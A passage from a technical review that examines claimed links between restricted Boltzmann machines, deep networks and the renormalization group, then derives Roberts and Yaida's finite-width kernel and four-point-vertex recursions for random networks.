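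They then computed $\langle v_ih_a\rangle$, the product of spin $i$ and hidden unit $a$ averaged over configurations. A block spin correlates most strongly with the spins in and around its own block, so its map of $\langle v_ih_a\rangle$ over the lattice has one bright spot. The trained machines also produced bright spots, although the architecture did not encode which spins were neighbours.

To compare the spots quantitatively, they multiplied $\langle v_ih_a\rangle$ by $\langle v_jh_a\rangle$, averaged the product over the hidden units, and plotted this average against the distance between $i$ and $j$. The average fell roughly linearly for both the RG and the RBMs, by an amount of order $10^{-4}$, but the RBM curves had a constant offset that the paper does not explain. In a larger run, from 48 by 48 spins to 24 by 24, the RBM curve rose again slightly near the largest separations, and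 some hidden units had several bright spots instead of one.

The measure has limits. De Mello Koch and her coauthors tried it on artificial maps. White noise gave no trend and fine checkerboards gave several peaks, but a checkerboard with squares half as wide as the lattice gave a curve much like those of the RG and the RBMs. A hidden unit that copies one spin would also have a bright spot, because the copied spin correlates with its neighbours. A layer of 1024 units that copied all 1024 spins would therefore have a spot for every unit without coarse-graining anything. The maps show that each unit responds to a region of the magnet, which the mapping between RBMs and the RG does not guarantee, but they don't show that the layer averages over that region.

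### The temperature of each layer

The same paper tracked temperature through a stack of three RBMs with layers of 4096, 1024, 256 and 64 units, trained on configurations at $T_c$. A second network, trained to sort Ising configurations by temperature, estimated the temperature at each layer. For inputs at $T=2$ and at $T_c$, the estimate jumped to a high temperature early in the stack and stayed there. For inputs at $T=2.7$, the estimate was lower at the third hidden layer than at the second. Three steps of block averaging on a 64 by 64 lattice gave estimates of about 2.3, 4.8 and 11. De Mello Koch and colleagues took this as a doubling at each step, as they expected from the RG, and concluded that the mismatch with the RBM results casts doubt on identifying layers with RG steps.

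The paper's benchmark is not quite right. Close to the transition, a renormalization step doubles the distance from $T_c$, not the temperature, and a magnet at $T=2$, which is below $T_c$, should get colder. The paper also gives two starting temperatures for the block-averaging run, 2.7 in the text and $T_c$ in the caption. The value of 2.7 is more plausible. The exact correlation length at that temperature is about 3.4 sites, and halving it three times gives temperatures of about 3.2, 4.9 and 13 for a magnet with only nearest-neighbour couplings. The second and third readings are close to the last two of these, but the first is below the starting temperature, which no correct step could produce.

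The stack appeared to heat a magnet that should have cooled, but the high reading may come from the arrangement of the hidden units rather than a failure of the stack. The hidden units of an RBM have no natural order or sign. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights and biases, or reversing a unit's sign along with its weights and bias, leaves the machine's distribution over the visible spins unchanged. Training therefore does nothing to place neighbouring patches of the magnet at neighbouring positions in the hidden layer. A thermometer calibrated on a proper lattice would read even a cold magnet as hot if someone had shuffled its spins and flipped half of them.

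The paper mentions no step that sorts the units or aligns their signs. It reports RG-like curves for correlations between the original lattice and either hidden layer of the two-RBM stack, but not for those between the two hidden layers, where a scrambled order would matter. So the jump in temperature may reflect the labelling of the units more than coarse-graining.

### Dropping short wavelengths

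A follow-up paper, *Why Unsupervised Deep Networks Generalize* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and de Mello Koch, 2020), makes the much stronger claim that a trained RBM carries out an RG transformation by discarding high-momentum modes. Momentum here means inverse wavelength, so these modes vary over short distances. In a free field, whose modes do not interact, integrating out the short wavelengths amounts to dropping them.

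The main experiment used an RBM with 6400 visible and 1600 hidden units, which stood for lattices of 80 by 80 and 40 by 40 sites, and 40,000 Ising configurations at $T=4$. The analysis splits the weight matrix by singular value decomposition,

$$W=\sum_k s_k\,u_kw_k^{T}.$$

Each $u_k$ is a pattern on the visible lattice, $w_k$ is the matching pattern on the hidden units, and the singular value $s_k$ gives the strength with which the weights pass one to the other. Three findings support the claim:

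- The singular values fell along nearly the same curve as those of a block-averaging matrix. The blocks had to overlap, and the fit involved choosing their size.
- The visible patterns with the largest singular values contained only long wavelengths.
- The corresponding hidden patterns equalled the visible ones with the short wavelengths removed, once one allowed for the coarser lattice.

The last two also held in the second and third layers of a stack, and for networks trained on handwritten digits, flowers and clouds.

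The data's variance explains much of this. De Mello Koch and colleagues compared the 200 strongest visible patterns with the training data's first 200 principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Of the 200 overlaps, 177 exceeded 0.8, where 1 means the directions are the same. If the statistics are the same everywhere on a lattice, the principal components are waves. In a magnet whose neighbouring spins tend to align, long waves have the largest variance, so any method that keeps the directions of greatest variance will drop the short waves.

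In an antiferromagnet, where neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions, the checkerboard pattern has the largest variance and the shortest wavelength on the lattice. The same network should therefore keep the finest detail and discard the long-wavelength patterns. At $T=4$, the correlation length is only about 1.1 sites, so there is also little large-scale structure for a network to learn.

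The order of the hidden units is also a problem for the match between hidden and visible patterns. Wavelengths on the hidden layer are meaningful only if its 1600 units sit in the right places on a 40 by 40 grid, and the training objective cannot put them there. Starting from block-averaging weights would put them there, and the paper says the cloud network started this way. For the flowers, however, it describes an RBM that started from random weights, and it is hard to see how an ordered grid could emerge from those. The comparison of singular values is unaffected because they do not depend on the order of the units.

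As a practical result, De Mello Koch and her coauthors computed the weights of an autoencoder directly from the training images. An autoencoder is a network that reproduces its input from a smaller set of numbers. They took the principal components as visible patterns, removed the short wavelengths from these to get the hidden patterns, and estimated each singular value by block-averaging the visible pattern and measuring what was left. They called the result a renormalization group machine and used it as a starting point for ordinary training.

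On the MNIST digits, two passes through the data from this start gave about the same quality as eight from the usual one. On 3,670 flower photographs, ten passes gave better reconstructions than a thousand from random weights. The reported saving, a factor of 4 to 100 in passes through the data, comes from these comparisons of reconstructed pictures.

The speed-up shows that the computed weights are a good starting point for training. Plain block averaging also beat random weights in these experiments, though by less, and on 200 by 200 flower images it let training converge when a random start had failed. To credit the RG with the speed-up, one would need to compare the computed weights with weights that use the principal components but arrange the hidden patterns in some other way.

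### Flows that run towards the critical temperature

Another group of experiments applies one RBM repeatedly instead of stacking several. In *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018) trained RBMs with 100 visible units and between 16 and 400 hidden units on a 10 by 10 Ising lattice, using 1,000 configurations at each of 25 temperatures from 0 to 6. They then fed a configuration into the visible layer, sampled the hidden units, sampled the visible units from those, and repeated this up to a thousand times. They used a three-layer network to measure the temperature of the configurations.

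With 64 hidden units, configurations that began at $T=0$ reached a measured temperature near $T_c$ within several rounds, while those from $T=6$ took about fifty. Both then stayed near $T_c$. Leaving the temperatures nearest to $T_c$ out of the training set made no difference.

Iso and colleagues note that an RG flow runs the other way, away from $T_c$, because the distance from $T_c$ is a relevant parameter and grows with each step. They argue that critical configurations contain clusters of all sizes and so combine the features of every temperature the machine was trained on, which would make them a stable end point.

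A simpler explanation for why the process settles is that sampling back and forth between the two layers is the standard way to draw examples from an RBM. From any starting configuration, it converges to the machine's own distribution over its visible units, which training has fitted to the data. The end point should therefore depend on the training set. Machines trained only at temperatures from 4 to 6 did drift to high temperatures, and those trained only at $T=0$ drifted to zero. The size of the hidden layer also mattered. With 225 hidden units, the temperature reading passed through $T_c$ after about ten rounds and kept rising.

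These repetitions are not depth. Every round uses the same weights and returns a configuration of 100 spins, so nothing gets coarser. One can draw the process as a very deep network with identical layers, but a trained deep network has different weights in each layer, and each layer feeds the next instead of reconstructing its own input. (Gong and Xia have yet another variable in place of depth. In their account the coupling of an Ising chain falls to zero as training time goes on.)

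That leaves the question of why the reading settles at $T_c$ and not at some other temperature, or over a broad range. Veiga and Vicente (2020), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machine Flows and The Critical Temperature of Ising models*, traced this to the thermometer. They reproduced the flow on 10 by 10 and 100 by 100 lattices, and then removed the information that could have taught the machine about the critical point:

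- They trained on configurations from a mean-field model, in which a spin responds to the average of the others and the correlations between neighbours are wrong. The reading still went to 2.269.
- They trained only on perfectly ordered and perfectly random configurations, which contain no trace of a square lattice. The result was the same.
- They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, drawn afresh at every step from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and spread as the trained ones. The reading went to 2.269 again.

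The magnetization per spin settled at about 0.65 for the original data on the small lattice, 0.55 for the mean-field data and 0.33 for the mixture of ordered and random configurations, but the thermometer gave the same temperature for all three. Veiga and Vicente argue that the thermometer assigns the critical temperature to a wide range of partly ordered configurations, so any process that adds some order to random spins and some disorder to aligned ones will appear to flow to $T_c$. The information about the square lattice was in the thermometer, which had been trained on real Ising configurations.

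De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng had examined the same kind of flow with a test that relies less on the thermometer. At $T_c$, the correlation between two spins a distance $r$ apart falls as $r^{-2\Delta}$ with $\Delta=1/8$, and the correlation between local energies falls the same way with $\Delta=1$. In a machine with 100 visible and 81 hidden units, the spin exponent was slightly below 1/8 for configurations that the thermometer measured at $T=2.2$ and slightly above it for those at 2.3, as expected.

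The energy exponent did not converge, and its error bars were larger than the range of the plot, whereas simulated Ising configurations on the same lattice gave about 1.02. The authors concluded that the flow reproduces the large-scale structure but not the small-scale structure. However, the spin test is not very demanding, because $r^{-1/4}$ falls by only a third between one site and five, while $r^{-2}$ falls by a factor of 25.

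### Training a network to predict distant spins

A network can produce a correct RG flow if its training objective asks for one. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, divided a lattice into a small block $\mathcal V$, a buffer around it, and the environment $\mathcal E$ beyond the buffer. They looked for hidden variables $\mathcal H$ that depend only on the block but reveal as much as possible about the environment. The measure is the mutual information,

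$$I=\Big\langle\ln\frac{P(\mathcal H\mid\mathcal E)}{P(\mathcal H)}\Big\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over the joint distribution of $\mathcal H$ and $\mathcal E$. The mutual information is zero when the two are independent. The buffer prevents the network from scoring well merely by tracking the spins just outside the block.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel first trained two ordinary RBMs to learn the distributions of the block and of the block together with its environment. They then trained a third, which produced the hidden variables, to maximize an estimate of $I$. With one hidden unit for a 2 by 2 block, the third RBM gave all four spins equal weight, as Kadanoff's block spin does. They applied this rule across a 128 by 128 lattice, trained new networks on the coarser configurations, and repeated the procedure up to four times.

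Magnets that started above $T_c$ became hotter and those below became colder, and the point where the flow divided gave $T_c$ to within 1%. They also estimated the exponent $\nu$ in $\xi\propto|T-T_c|^{-\nu}$ as $1.0\pm0.15$, where the exact value is 1. They measured temperature from correlations or from the mutual information itself rather than with a trained classifier, so the objection to Iso and colleagues' thermometer does not apply. But they chose the block size and the tiling of the lattice themselves, and the network found the coarse-graining rule given those choices.

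Their second example shows how this objective differs from the usual one. In the dimer model, short rods cover a lattice so that every site touches exactly one rod. The variables that matter over long distances resemble an electric field rather than the rods themselves, and physicists find them by a mathematical mapping. The mutual-information network learned filters for these fields without being given the mapping. Koch-Janusz and Ringel had also added pairs of tightly coupled spins that interacted with nothing else, and the network gave them zero weight.

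RBMs trained in the usual way, by minimizing relative entropy, learned filters orthogonal to the correct ones. Koch-Janusz and Ringel conclude that standard RBMs "do not generally perform RG", which contradicts Mehta and Schwab's claim.

If the two spins of an added pair always agree, a model that treats them as independent incurs a relative entropy of $\ln2\approx0.69$ per pair. Ordinary training therefore favours hidden units that track the pairs, even though each pair has zero mutual information with the environment, the distant part of the lattice. In the Ising model the two objectives happen to favour similar variables, because the strongest local pattern, agreement between neighbours, also builds up over long distances. The Ising model is therefore a lenient test, and an RBM that forms blocks there may not find the right variables in another system. Training to reconstruct images also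 has no term that favours information about distant regions.

### Relative entropy from layer to layer

Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *Towards quantifying information flows*, used relative entropy as a single measure to track both an RG flow and the layers of a network. They computed it between the starting distribution and the distribution after each step or layer. For decimated Ising models, it rose quickly to a plateau whose height depended on the coupling. The curve had the same shape for feedforward networks.

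For the Ising chain one can work out what the number measures. After decimation the coarse distribution covers only the surviving spins. To compare it with the original, Erdmenger and colleagues in effect fill in the removed spins at random, with up and down equally likely. The relative entropy is then

$$D_n=N_{\text{removed}}\ln2-S(\text{removed}\mid\text{kept}),$$

where $S$ is the entropy that the removed spins have once one knows the rest. Removing another spin adds $\ln2$ minus that spin's remaining entropy, which can never be negative. So $D_n$ cannot fall, whichever spins one removes and in whatever order.

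The plateau arises because only $N$ spins are available to remove. Erdmenger and colleagues fitted its height with a trial function, having found no formula for strong coupling, but the exact value as a fraction of $N\ln2$ is $(J\tanh J-\ln\cosh J)/\ln2$. An alternative to decimation that nobody would call an RG step is to cut off half of the chain each time and leave the other half untouched. For $J=1$ the two procedures compare as follows:

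| Steps taken | $D_n/(N\ln2)$, removing every second spin | $D_n/(N\ln2)$, cutting off half the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Many | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Cutting the chain changes neither the coupling nor the correlation length, yet the curve rises to the same plateau. Any repeated removal of variables typically produces this pattern.

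The networks in the study had $\tanh$ activations and constant width, with 30 layers of 784 neurons for MNIST and 15 layers of 1024 neurons for greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The plots omit the last two layers, which were narrower. Erdmenger and colleagues measured the relative entropy before and after training. Training raised the plateau somewhat but did not change the shape of the curve, so the shape is not evidence of anything the networks learned.

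The curve levels off because the calculation treats each layer as a set of independent Gaussian variables, whose spread changes over the first few layers and then settles. This is not evidence of lost information. $\tanh$ has an inverse, and a square matrix of random weights almost always has one too, so in exact arithmetic one could recover the input from any of the equal-width layers.

When layers narrowed with depth, as they would in a network that coarse-grains, the relative entropy could fall or even become negative. The usual proof that relative entropy is never negative assumes two distributions over the same variables, but here the distributions describe different layers. Erdmenger and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the width fixed, which also removed the narrowing, the feature that most resembles decimation.

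They had hoped that relative entropy would reveal the critical point, but the networks' curves looked alike on both sides of the critical weight variance, which is about 1.76 for a bias variance of 0.05. For the two-dimensional magnet, their approximate recursion failed above the critical coupling, where the relative entropy eventually went negative, so the magnet half of the comparison is largely inconclusive. In an exact calculation, the relative entropy would plateau at $\ln2$ minus the entropy per spin. This value is continuous at the transition and only its slope diverges, so even a perfect measurement would show the critical point faintly.

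## How the preactivation distribution changes from layer to layer

Most of the experiments on spin systems looked for signs of an RG flow in trained networks. For networks with random weights and a fixed input, one can calculate how the preactivation distribution flows from each layer to the next.

Radford Neal introduced the infinite-width limit in 1996 for networks with one hidden layer, whose outputs have a Gaussian distribution in this limit. Other theorists later extended the result to deeper networks. Yaida (2019) worked out the leading correction for hidden layers that are wide but finite in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, and Roberts and Yaida rederive it in their book by a different method. Yaida wanted the output distribution as a prior for Bayesian inference, meaning the probability given to each possible function before seeing any data. In the book,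 it is the starting point for a theory of training.

For a single input, the derivation needs little more than the one-dimensional Gaussian.

### The first layer

A first-layer preactivation is

$$z_i^{(1)}=b_i+\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}W_{ij}x_j .$$

The $x_j$ are fixed numbers, so this is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables, which is itself Gaussian. Its mean is zero and its variance is

$$K^{(1)}=C_b+\frac{C_W}{n_0}\sum_j x_j^2 .$$

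This holds exactly at any width. The neurons are also independent, because each has its own weights and bias. The action is therefore a sum of terms $z_i^2/2K^{(1)}$, with no interaction between neurons.

When the network processes two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the same weights act on both, so a neuron's two preactivations are correlated, with covariance $C_b+\frac{C_W}{n_0}\sum_j x_jx'_j$. Different neurons are still independent.

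### One random variance for the whole second layer

A second-layer preactivation has the same form, with $\sigma(z_j^{(1)})$ in place of $x_j$. In any particular network the first layer's signals are definite numbers. If one holds them fixed and averages only over the second layer's weights and biases, the argument for the first layer applies again. The second-layer preactivations are independent Gaussian variables with variance

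$$\hat G^{(2)}=C_b+\frac{C_W}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma\big(z_j^{(1)}\big)^2 ,$$

where $n$ is the width of the first layer. The hat marks $\hat G$ as random, since the first layer's signals differ from network to network. But within one network every second-layer neuron has the same $\hat G$, because they all receive the same signals. If the first layer happens to respond strongly to the input, all the second-layer preactivations spread more widely.

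Averaging over the first layer mixes Gaussians of different variances, which gives a non-Gaussian distribution that produces values of very large and very small magnitude more often than a Gaussian with the same overall variance. It also makes the neurons dependent. Two second-layer preactivations still have zero correlation, since each is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the value of the other. But their magnitudes are correlated, because a large value in one neuron makes a large $\hat G$ more likely, and hence large values in the others. Summing over the middle spin in the Ising chain similarly coupled the two outer spins, which had no direct coupling before.

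The effect is extreme in a network with a single ReLU neuron in its first layer and no biases. In half of all such networks that neuron is off, so every second-layer preactivation is exactly zero. With $n$ neurons, all of them are off with probability $2^{-n}$.

To measure the effect in general, write $\langle\cdot\rangle_K$ for an average over a Gaussian variable $z$ with mean zero and variance $K$. The mean of $\hat G^{(2)}$ over the ensemble is the kernel of the second layer,

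$$K^{(2)}=C_b+C_W\langle\sigma(z)^2\rangle_{K^{(1)}} .$$

Since $\hat G^{(2)}$ contains an average of $n$ independent terms, its variance is proportional to $1/n$. Roberts and Yaida write this variance as $V^{(2)}/n$, with

$$V^{(2)}=C_W^2\Big[\langle\sigma(z)^4\rangle_{K^{(1)}}-\langle\sigma(z)^2\rangle_{K^{(1)}}^2\Big].$$

$V$ is called the four-point vertex because it appears in averages of four preactivations. For two different neurons, $z_1^2$ and $z_2^2$ have covariance $V/n$. For one neuron, the average of $z^4$ exceeds the Gaussian value of $3K^2$ by $3V/n$. As $n$ goes to infinity, $\hat G$ stops fluctuating and the second layer becomes a set of independent Gaussian neurons, like the first layer.

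Preactivations can become non-Gaussian even when the activation function is linear. For $\sigma(z)=z$ with $C_b=0$ and $C_W=1$, the formula gives $V^{(2)}=2K^2$. This happens because a signal that reaches the second layer has been multiplied by two random weights, and the product of two Gaussian numbers is not Gaussian.

### The recursions for K and V

From the third layer on, the preceding layer's preactivations are not exactly Gaussian. For a single input, this departure comes entirely from the randomness of $\hat G$. Given $\hat G^{(\ell)}$, the neurons of layer $\ell$ are independent Gaussian variables with variance $\hat G^{(\ell)}$, and $\hat G^{(\ell+1)}$ is an average over them. It is therefore enough to follow one random number, $\hat G$, from layer to layer, and to leading order in $1/n$ only its mean and variance matter.

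The mean follows the kernel recursion,

$$K^{(\ell+1)}=C_b+C_W\big\langle\sigma(z)^2\big\rangle_{K^{(\ell)}} .$$

The first term is the variance of the new bias, and the second is the average squared activation from layer $\ell$, scaled by the new weights. For two inputs, $\sigma(z)\sigma(z')$ replaces $\sigma(z)^2$, and the average is over a pair of correlated Gaussian variables.

The variance of $\hat G$ follows the recursion

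$$V^{(\ell+1)}=C_W^2\Big[\langle\sigma^4\rangle_{K^{(\ell)}}-\langle\sigma^2\rangle_{K^{(\ell)}}^2\Big]+\frac{n_\ell}{n_{\ell-1}}\left(\frac{dK^{(\ell+1)}}{dK^{(\ell)}}\right)^{2}V^{(\ell)} ,$$

starting from $V^{(1)}=0$. The first term is new randomness. Layer $\ell$ has only $n_\ell$ neurons, so its average squared signal differs from network to network even when $\hat G^{(\ell)}$ does not. This is the only source of randomness in the second layer's variance.

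The second term comes from randomness in earlier layers. If $\hat G^{(\ell)}$ in a particular network is slightly above its mean, the next layer's variance shifts by that excess times the slope of the kernel recursion, $dK^{(\ell+1)}/dK^{(\ell)}$. The slope is squared because $V$ measures a variance. The ratio of widths appears only because $V^{(\ell)}$ is defined with a factor of $1/n_{\ell-1}$ taken out, where $n_{\ell-1}$ is the width of the previous layer.

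Roberts and Yaida do not write the inherited term with a derivative. They have the average $\frac{C_W}{2K^2}\langle\sigma^2(z^2-K)\rangle_K$, which equals the slope. (The single-input formula in Yaida's appendix leaves out a factor of $K$ at this point, so as printed it is correct only for $K=1$. The general recursion in the main text is right.)

With several inputs, $V$ depends on four of them at a time, and the derivation is longer. Yaida alternates between averages of the preactivations and averages of the activations $\sigma(z)$. Averaging over weights and biases leads from the activations of one layer to the preactivations of the next, and averaging over those preactivations leads to the activations of the same layer. At each stage Yaida sorts the terms by how often the same neuron appears in them and keeps those of order $1/n$. The proof is by induction, showing that if the departure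 from a Gaussian is of order $1/n$ in one layer, it is of the same order in the next.

Finite width also shifts the mean of $\hat G$ slightly away from $K$ when the kernel recursion is nonlinear, because the average of the recursion's output then differs from its output at the average input. Yaida calls this shift the self-energy, a term from quantum field theory, and gives a third recursion for it. Roberts and Yaida also derive it but mostly set it aside, because it only slightly changes a variance that is already present at infinite width, whereas $V$ is the leading source of interaction between neurons.

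### A ReLU network with numbers

Take a ReLU network with $C_b=0$ and $C_W=2$. The ReLU sets $z$ to zero half of the time and passes it unchanged the other half, so its averages are half those of a Gaussian variable:

$$\langle\sigma^2\rangle_K=\tfrac12K,\qquad \langle\sigma^4\rangle_K=\tfrac12\cdot3K^2=\tfrac32K^2 .$$

The kernel recursion gives $K^{(2)}=2\cdot\tfrac12K=K$, so $K$ is unchanged. For the four-point vertex,

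$$V^{(2)}=4\Big(\tfrac32K^2-\tfrac14K^2\Big)=5K^2 .$$

If the input's average squared entry is 1, then $K=2$ and $V^{(2)}=20$. With 100 neurons in the first layer, $\hat G^{(2)}$ has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20/100}\approx0.45$. The next table shows how quickly the distribution of second-layer preactivations approaches a Gaussian as the first layer gets wider.

| First-layer width | Spread of $\hat G^{(2)}$, relative to its mean | Correlation between $z_1^2$ and $z_2^2$ | Average of $z^4$, compared with a Gaussian |
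|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 0.14 | 50% higher |
| 100 | 22% | 0.02 | 5% higher |
| 1000 | 7% | 0.002 | 0.5% higher |

At width 100, the distribution of a single neuron's preactivation is hard to distinguish from a Gaussian, but two randomly drawn networks can easily differ by 30% in the variance of their second-layer preactivations.

The kernel recursion here has slope 1, so all of $V^{(2)}$ carries over to the next layer, which adds its own $5K^2$. With equal widths, this gives $V^{(3)}=10K^2$. At a width of 100, the variance of $\hat G^{(3)}$ is therefore approximately $0.1K^2$. The exact value is $0.1025K^2$, so the neglected terms are still small.

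For two inputs, the kernel changes even with these settings. Suppose the inputs have the same size and are orthogonal, so their first-layer preactivations are uncorrelated. The average of $\sigma(z)\sigma(z')$ is then $K/2\pi$, and the second-layer covariance is $K/\pi$, which gives a correlation of 0.32. This correlation appears because the ReLU's outputs are never negative, so they have positive averages for both inputs, and the same weights multiply both sets of outputs.

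Yaida tested the theory on one 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit from MNIST. The networks had two hidden layers, with $n$ and $2n$ neurons, and a single output. For each $n$, Yaida recorded the outputs of a million random networks and compared their distribution with the predicted distribution. The two agreed down to $n\approx10$ for linear networks, $n\approx30$ for ReLU networks and $n\approx100$ for networks with $\sigma(z)=z^2$.

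The recursion for $V$ explains most of the large difference between these limits. At those widths, the variance of the last layer's $\hat G$ is $0.3K^2$, $0.25K^2$ and $0.48K^2$ respectively, so the prediction held until the correction was a sizeable fraction of the leading term. Roberts and Yaida publish no such plots, but they say they checked every formula numerically and kept the results in their own notebooks.

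### The quartic action

To compare the flow with an RG flow, Roberts and Yaida express it through an action. For a single input, the distribution of $m$ neurons in layer $\ell$ follows from averaging over $\hat G$. At a fixed $\hat G$, the probability density is proportional to $\hat G^{-m/2}e^{-Q/2\hat G}$, where $Q=\sum_i z_i^2$. One writes $\hat G$ as $K$ plus a small fluctuation, expands to second order, and averages, using the fact that the fluctuation has variance $V/n_{\ell-1}$. Minus the logarithm of the result is

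$$S(z)=\frac g2\sum_i z_i^2-\frac v8\sum_{i,j}z_i^2z_j^2 ,\qquad g\approx\frac1K,\qquad v\approx\frac{V}{n_{\ell-1}K^4} .$$

The quadratic term alone would describe independent Gaussian neurons. The quartic term couples every neuron to itself and to every other neuron. Its minus sign lowers the action when several neurons have large preactivations at once, which makes such configurations more likely.

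For a single input, $V$ comes from a variance and cannot be negative. Taken literally, $e^{-S}$ would therefore grow without limit at large $z$ and could not be a probability density. The action is useful only as an expansion to first order in $v$, and both derivations use it that way.

Both couplings run with depth, since $g$ depends on the kernel $K$ and $v$ depends on both $V$ and $K$. In the ReLU network above, $g$ stays at $1/K$ to leading order, while the quartic coupling $v$ rises from zero in the first layer to $5/nK^2$ in the second and $10/nK^2$ in the third. No odd powers of $z$ appear, because changing the sign of every weight and bias in a layer flips the sign of its preactivations but leaves the ensemble unchanged. Terms with six preactivations are of order $1/n^2$.

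With several inputs, $g$ and $v$ become tables of numbers that depend on the inputs, unlike a magnet's couplings, which are properties of the magnet itself. In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, an essay that previews the book, Roberts (2021) counts the couplings needed to describe the distribution of a network's output on $N$ inputs. A general distribution needs a number that grows exponentially with $N$, while the infinite-width limit needs about $N^2$ and the first correction about $N^4$. Allowing for symmetries, ten inputs require 55 entries for the kernel and 1,540 for the four-point vertex.

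Roberts therefore considers the first correction a good compromise. The infinite-width theory is simpler, but it cannot describe how a network learns new features, because the network's internal features do not change during training in that theory.

### Why the quadratic coupling depends on the number of neurons

The value $g\approx1/K$ is only the leading approximation. The expansion that gives the quartic term also corrects the quadratic one:

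$$g_m=\frac1K+\frac{(m+2)\,V}{2n_{\ell-1}K^3} ,$$

leaving aside the small shift in the mean of $\hat G$. The correction depends on $m$, the number of neurons that the action describes. In the second layer of a ReLU network whose first layer has 1,000 neurons, $g_m$ is $1.0075/K$ for one neuron, $1.03/K$ for ten and about $1.26/K$ for a hundred.

A neuron's variance cannot depend on how many of its neighbours the action includes. But the quartic term couples the neuron to every neighbour in the action, and with $g$ fixed, each coupling would increase the variance. So $g$ must be larger when the action includes more neurons.

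Integrating out neurons gives the same result. The quartic term contains $-\frac v4z_i^2z_k^2$ for each pair of a kept neuron $i$ and a dropped neuron $k$. Averaging over the dropped neuron replaces $z_k^2$ with roughly $K$ and leaves $-\frac{vK}4z_i^2$. Each dropped neuron therefore lowers $g$ by $vK/2$.

This also shows why the expansion works. If the action covered an entire layer of width $n$, the quadratic and quartic terms would both be of order $n$, so the quartic term would not be a small correction. But each average in the calculations involves only a few neurons, so the action never needs to cover the whole layer. For ten neurons and a previous layer of 1,000, the quadratic term is typically about 5 and the quartic term about 0.06. Roberts and Yaida recommend expressing results in terms of the variance and the four-point vertex, which don't depend on how many neurons the action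 covers.

This running happens within one layer. Depth stays fixed, and the coupling changes because the description leaves out some of the variables.

### Earlier layers as short wavelengths

Roberts and Yaida base their RG reading on how physicists treat a field $\phi$, a quantity with a value at every point in space and time. One splits the field into a rapidly varying part $\phi^+$, made of short wavelengths, and a slowly varying part $\phi^-$. Experiments at large scales depend only on $\phi^-$, so one integrates out the rest:

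$$e^{-S_{\text{eff}}(\phi^-)}=\int d\phi^+\,e^{-S_{\text{full}}(\phi^+,\phi^-)} .$$

Physicists do this in stages, starting with the shortest wavelengths, and the couplings change at each stage. The electric charge, for example, depends on the distance at which one measures it.

In the network, the counterpart of $\phi$ is the collection of preactivations in all layers. Their joint action for a single input, up to a constant, is

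$$S_{\text{full}}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left[\frac{1}{2\hat G^{(\ell)}}\sum_i\big(z_i^{(\ell)}\big)^2+\frac{n_\ell}{2}\ln\hat G^{(\ell)}\right].$$

Each $\hat G^{(\ell)}$ depends on the preactivations of the layer before, except $\hat G^{(1)}$, which is just $K^{(1)}$. The action therefore couples neighbouring layers and no others. (The book's version of this formula omits the logarithm, which comes from the normalization of the Gaussians. Its derivation of the quartic action does include it.)

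Someone who cares only about the output can integrate out every earlier layer:

$$e^{-S_{\text{eff}}(z^{(L)})}=\int dz^{(1)}\cdots dz^{(L-1)}\,e^{-S_{\text{full}}} .$$

This has the same form as the equation for $\phi^-$. One can do the integrals one layer at a time, starting with the first, and each integral is a step of the recursions for $K$ and $V$. Roberts and Yaida draw the correspondence as follows.

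| Field theory | Neural network |
|---|---|
| The full field, with all its wavelengths | The preactivations of all layers |
| Short wavelengths, which one integrates out first | The preactivations of the early layers |
| The long wavelengths that remain | The output |
| Couplings that change with scale | Couplings that change with depth |
| From short distances to long ones | From input to output |

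A note to physicists describes the last row as a flow from the ultraviolet to the infrared, the usual terms for short and long wavelengths.

Roberts mentions two differences between deep learning and quantum field theory, which he thinks don't matter at this level of description. Deep learning is a classical statistical theory, not a quantum one, and its variables "are not organized into fields". The second difference affects the comparison, because wavelength is a property of fields. The preactivations within a layer have no positions in space and therefore no wavelength, so the order of the layers has to supply the scale. A later section covers whether it can.

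### Representation group flow

Roberts and Yaida call their flow "representation group flow", which has the same initials as renormalization group flow. Each neuron computes a number from the input, and they call this function a feature. The features of one layer together form a representation of the input, which gives the flow its name. They apologize for the name, partly because mathematicians already have an unrelated subject called group representation theory.

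One can read the recursions in two ways. In the first, the network has a fixed depth $L$ and a signal passes through it, so $V^{(3)}$ describes the third layer of a network that may have many more. In the second, $\ell$ is the depth of the whole network, and the recursion describes how the output changes when the network gains a layer. The number of outputs stays the same, and the new hidden layer, of width about $n$, goes just before them.

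The same equations describe a hidden layer and an output layer because a layer's distribution doesn't depend on later layers. For the ReLU network with equal widths, the third layer's four-point vertex is $10K^2$ whether it is a hidden layer in a ten-layer network or the output of a three-layer network.

The first reading is closer to the physicist's procedure, in which the system stays the same while its description changes. In the second, each step produces a different ensemble of networks. But the second reading is about what depth does to a network, which is the question that interests Roberts and Yaida most. If $V$ shrank with depth, it would be irrelevant in the RG sense, and deep networks would behave more and more like the simple infinite-width ones, but Roberts and Yaida find that it is relevant.

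### From "reminiscent" to "precisely"

The claims for the correspondence grew stronger between 2019 and 2021. In the earlier paper, Yaida called the procedure "reminiscent of renormalization-group flow" and wrote that it "closely resembles" such a flow, with layers corresponding to scales. In the book, Roberts and Yaida call the parallel complete. They describe how physicists integrate out a field scale by scale, write that this is "precisely what we have been doing" for neural networks, and add in a footnote that nobody had made the relationship precise before.

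The recursions did not change between Yaida's paper and the book, which credits the paper with deriving them first. The book adds a derivation through the action, which shows the couplings explicitly, and a side-by-side comparison with field theory. The stronger wording is based on that comparison.

"Precisely" fairly describes the integration itself. In both cases one writes down a joint distribution, integrates out some of the variables and follows the couplings of those that remain. The book goes further when it describes the early layers as fine-grained and the output as coarse-grained, and Yaida's paper had already referred to coarse-graining "random variables at microscopic scales". The derivation of $K$ and $V$ doesn't use the distinction between fine and coarse. It needs only random weights, wide layers and that each layer takes its input from the one before.

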